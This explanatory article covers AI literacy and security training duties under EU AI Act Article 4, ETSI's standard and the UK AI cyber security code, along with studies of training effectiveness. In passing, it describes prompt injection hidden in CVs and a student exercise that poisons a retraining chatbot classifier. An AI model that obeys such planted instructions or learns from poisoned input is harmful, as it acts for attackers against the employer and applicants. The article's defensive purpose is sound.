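Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, changed the literacy duty in July 2026.

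The new duty is to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a comparison of the old and new versions by the law firm Osborne Clarke, also shows a new sentence under which organisations needn't guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. They must still take account of people's knowledge and experience, the context in which they use the system, and the people on whom they use it.

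The change makes it harder to fault an employer whose staff learned little from a reasonable course, but an employer that does nothing still breaches the duty. The amended article now also requires the European Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, to adopt recommendations that include common objectives.

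The duty applies to organisations of every size and sector, including those that only use a chatbot. The Act also covers deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output, so a British employer that uses AI to screen applicants for its Paris office should assume that Article 4 applies.

In *AI literacy*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says organisations don't have to run standardised training, obtain certificates or appoint an AI officer. It recommends that they record what they did, for how long and with whom, but warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if harm results.

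The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, which predates the amendment, warned that simply asking staff to read a system's instructions might in many cases be ineffective and insufficient. That warning remains sensible because the instructions for a recruitment assistant, for example, may explain how to read a score without mentioning who can influence it.

Article 4 doesn't specify any security content. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to become aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. Attacks are among those risks, but the definition doesn't name them. The Bundesnetzagentur's suggested curriculum moves from the basics of AI to the systems in use and then to role-specific training on technical, legal or ethical matters. An employer could cover all three stages without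 telling a recruiter that a CV can contain instructions to the AI system reading it.

The Omnibus kept the stricter duty to have trained and competent people oversee AI in recruitment and other high-risk uses, but that duty doesn't apply yet.

### What ETSI and the UK code require

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is explicit about security where Article 4 is vague. ETSI adopted its first principle, on awareness of threats to AI, almost word for word. Under both texts, an organisation must include AI security in its cyber security training, review the content regularly and tailor it to people's roles. All staff must keep up with the latest threats to AI and, where possible, the proposed defences. Developers must also receive training in secure coding and system design specific to AI.

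| | Article 4 | ETSI's standard | UK code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it addresses | Providers and deployers under the AI Act | Developers, system operators and data custodians | The same three groups |
| Legal force | Binding | None by itself; a contract can require it | Voluntary |
| Who should learn | Staff and others who operate or use AI for the organisation | All staff, with extra training for developers | The same |
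| Security content | Not specified | Required, but without a list of attacks | The same |

ETSI set 30 September 2026 as the deadline for publishing or endorsing the text as a national standard. A national standard is not a law, so employers usually have to follow it only if they have promised to. In the UK code, "shall" marks a requirement for organisations that choose to follow it.

Neither text specifies which attacks a trainer should cover. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, commissioned by the UK government, comes closer by listing common threats, including poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model theft, prompt injection and excessive agency. A trainer could use this list to choose topics for developers and security staff, though most of it would be of little use to a recruiter.

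He also explains that the meaning of "regularly" in his guide depends on the risk, ranging from continuously or daily in high-risk cases to quarterly or yearly in low-risk ones. Yearly training would therefore suit the writing assistant better than an agent with access to a mailbox.

ETSI's standard also contains training duties under other headings. Operators must give users guidance on appropriate use, including the system's limitations and the ways it can fail. They must also tell users before a planned change of model. These duties matter because a general course in January can't prepare a recruiter for a function added in June.

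### How much training exists, and what it leaves out

In February 2026, 21% of European organisations provided no formal AI training, according to ISACA's poll of 681 professionals in audit, security, privacy and related work. The other 79% do not necessarily teach people about attacks, because the figure covers AI training of any kind, and a session on writing better prompts would count. The respondents also work for organisations that employ such specialists, and small firms probably train less, as they do in cyber security generally.

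Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, argue that company courses mostly teach people to be productive with AI, whereas the law is concerned with how systems fail and cause harm. Someone can write excellent prompts and still not recognise a misleading answer. Their brief also describes a market with no minimum quality standard, in which sellers benefit from courses that look compliant and have little reason to test whether people learned anything.

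Demand for such courses is likely to grow. Velasco and colleagues cite a 2025 employer survey in which 77% of firms planned to train staff to work alongside AI. They report that the UK has raised its target for training workers in AI from 7.5 million to 10 million by 2030, in partnership with Google, Microsoft and IBM. These companies know AI well but also sell it, so buyers should check whether a course explains when not to connect a tool.

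Velasco and colleagues propose a careful alternative to productivity training, with three cumulative levels based on how people work with AI. Everyone learns about invented answers, bias and exposure of data. People who use AI in their jobs learn how to check its output and when to escalate a problem. Those who oversee high-risk systems learn to recognise malfunctions, declining performance and bias, and to intervene. None of the three descriptions mentions someone deliberately misleading the system, so even this training can miss attacks.

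A recruiter trained only to expect mistakes from an AI will correct a strange score and move on. If she has also learned that a CV can be written to manipulate the AI, she'll keep the CV and report it, and the security team can check whether the same applicant sent others.

The levels also fit some roles better than others. Velasco and colleagues put people who buy high-risk tools at the top level, which makes sense because buyers decide so much. But a board member who never uses AI would stay at the lowest level, even though the board decides how much risk the organisation takes.

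Courses for developers have a narrower gap. According to David C, many courses on building AI systems include a module on prompt injection, but some don't, so an employer can't assume that a developer with a recent certificate has studied it. The employer can check by asking the developer's question in the table.

Capture-the-flag platforms have neglected attacks on machine learning too. Kakkad and colleagues asked 15 students what they had learned from the platforms' puzzles. Nine named attacks on websites and nine named cryptography, but only one named attacks on machine learning.

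### What the student exercises measured

Kakkad and colleagues built two 15-minute exercises to see whether puzzles could fill this gap. In the first, the students fed sentences to a model that sorted text into product categories and retrained itself on every sentence. They won when the model's confidence exceeded 80% on all six test sentences. This exercise contained no attack, but it showed how users' input changes a model that keeps learning.

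In the second exercise, participants had to attack a bakery's chatbot by sending it messages until it filed the bestselling cookie under the wrong product, so that customers could no longer order it. The same kind of poisoning threatens a mail filter that learns from its users' reports. The paper describes the exercises in terms of generative AI, but a conventional classifier sorted the chatbot's messages, and the task didn't involve prompt injection.

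The researchers judged the effect by asking the students how far they agreed with four statements before and after the exercises.

| Statement | Change after the exercises |
|---|---|
| Machine learning is interesting and I would like to learn more | None; most already agreed |
| These exercises are a good way to learn security | Slightly less agreement |
| They are a good way to learn other subjects, such as machine learning | More agreement |
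| Machine learning and security are unrelated | More disagreement |

The ratings measure students' opinions, not whether they could find the same weakness in another system or would remember it a month later. It is also unsurprising that people who have just broken a chatbot see a connection between machine learning and security.

The result is harder to generalise because of who took part. The recruitment posters asked for people enthusiastic about security or this kind of puzzle, 14 of the 15 participants had done puzzles before, and ten specialised in information security. Each received $50 for the hour. The study had no comparison group, so a good lecture might have changed the ratings as much. It shows that a short practical exercise on poisoning is feasible, although only 53% thought 15 minutes was enough for the second exercise.

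The 12 professionals in the same paper's other survey commonly recommended technical training for machine-learning engineers. One suggested hiring attackers to try to break the system, and another wanted AI and security teams to run joint exercises. These ideas are reasonable, but they too are opinions.

### Evidence from AI literacy courses and phishing training

Velasco and colleagues conclude that there is no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 calls for. Part of the reason is that there is no good measure of AI literacy. They cite a 2024 review which found that the validated tests were designed for students and the general public, and that few had undergone more than basic checks. They therefore advise against certificates for now, since a certificate would lend credibility to untested courses.

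Their conclusion leaves open whether training works. Some courses may work well without anyone having measured them, but an employer that buys one to improve security is relying on the seller's judgement and its own.

Training against phishing, fraudulent messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password, is a better-studied comparison. In a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, published in 2025, researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. Employees who clicked received one of several versions of training on the spot, except for a control group that received none. The trained groups fell for later messages less often, but by an average of under two percentage points. The researchers also found no significant link between recently completing the annual security course and avoiding the simulated attacks.

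Most employees spent very little time on the training page, so the trial mainly shows how unrequested training affects busy people. A longer course for people who want it might work better. The trial also covered only one health system.

Training people to be vigilant should achieve even less against hidden prompt injection than against phishing, because people can see a phishing email but a recruiter can't see white text on a white page. Training may work better for safe habits that involve a single decision. An employee who decides not to connect a chatbot to her mailbox, for example, doesn't have to make that decision again with every document.

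Most firms have too few people to measure whether their own training works. In the 2024 survey of UK chatbot users, about 24% of those who used one at work had connected it to another program. If a course cut that to 18%, a worthwhile improvement, an employer would need about 720 trained and 720 untrained users to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

As a simpler check, a small employer can put the test questions to the few people who set permissions, before the course and again three months later, and compare their answers with the actual settings. This wouldn't prove that the course caused an improvement, but it would show whether those people can now do what the employer needs.

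### Teaching everyone or relying on design

One reason not to rely on vigilance is that a small improvement in everyone's behaviour hardly helps when one mistake is enough to let an attacker in. If 100 employees receive a phishing email and each has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 99.997%. If training cuts each person's chance to 8%, the chance that at least one clicks is still 99.98%.

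Training helps more when each mistake does separate harm. In the same example, it reduces the expected number of clicks from ten to eight, so if each click exposes one person's files, two fewer people are affected on average. Pasting confidential text into a public chatbot is similar, because every employee who stops doing it reduces the amount leaked.

Training helps reporting even more. If each of the 100 employees has a 1% chance of reporting the email, the security team has a 63% chance of hearing about it. If training raises each person's chance to 3%, the team's chance rises to 95%. This assumes that people act independently, which they may not, but the general point holds because one report is enough to alert the team, just as one mistake is enough for the attacker. ETSI recommends encouraging employees to report possible security risks in AI systems. An employer can support this with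 a single address for reports and a promise not to punish people who admit a mistake.

Unlike training, secure design doesn't depend on staff being alert or experienced. If the model that reads CVs has no access to the mailbox, an instruction hidden in a CV can't make it send email, even when the recruiter is tired, new or in a hurry.

But safeguards designed into an organisation's AI systems don't cover tools that staff adopt on their own. When a recruiter uploads CVs to her private chatbot account, the employer's permissions don't apply, and she has unknowingly become both the developer and the buyer of a small system. The case for training everyone is strongest here, and the training can be short. She needs to know which tools the employer has approved, that other people's documents can contain instructions the chatbot may follow, and that she should ask before connecting a tool to anything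 else. The employer must also offer an approved tool that does the job, because staff won't keep following a rule that stops them from doing their work.

Design also depends on people who understand it. Somebody has to know that the assistant shouldn't be able to email just any address, and has to resist when a manager asks to remove that restriction. Some spending on training is therefore also spending on design. An employer with 1,000 staff would need 500 working hours to give everyone a half-hour course. Two days of training for the 25 people who build, buy or configure its AI systems would take about 375 hours. If the employer can do only one, the second is probably the better choice, because a single permission set by one of the 25 affects every CV the assistant reads.

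Developers and buyers therefore need the deepest training, preferably on the systems they work on. Security teams learn most from drills because they must act quickly in unfamiliar conditions. Managers and board members are likely to gain more from an hour spent answering the test questions about a real project than from a general course on AI.

People who review an AI system's output need both training and the means to check it. A recruiter who approves an AI assistant's shortlist is a safeguard, so she needs to know what kind of error to look for, but she also needs the original CVs and time to read them. When organisations rely on human oversight to control a risk, ETSI requires them to build and maintain technical measures that support that oversight.
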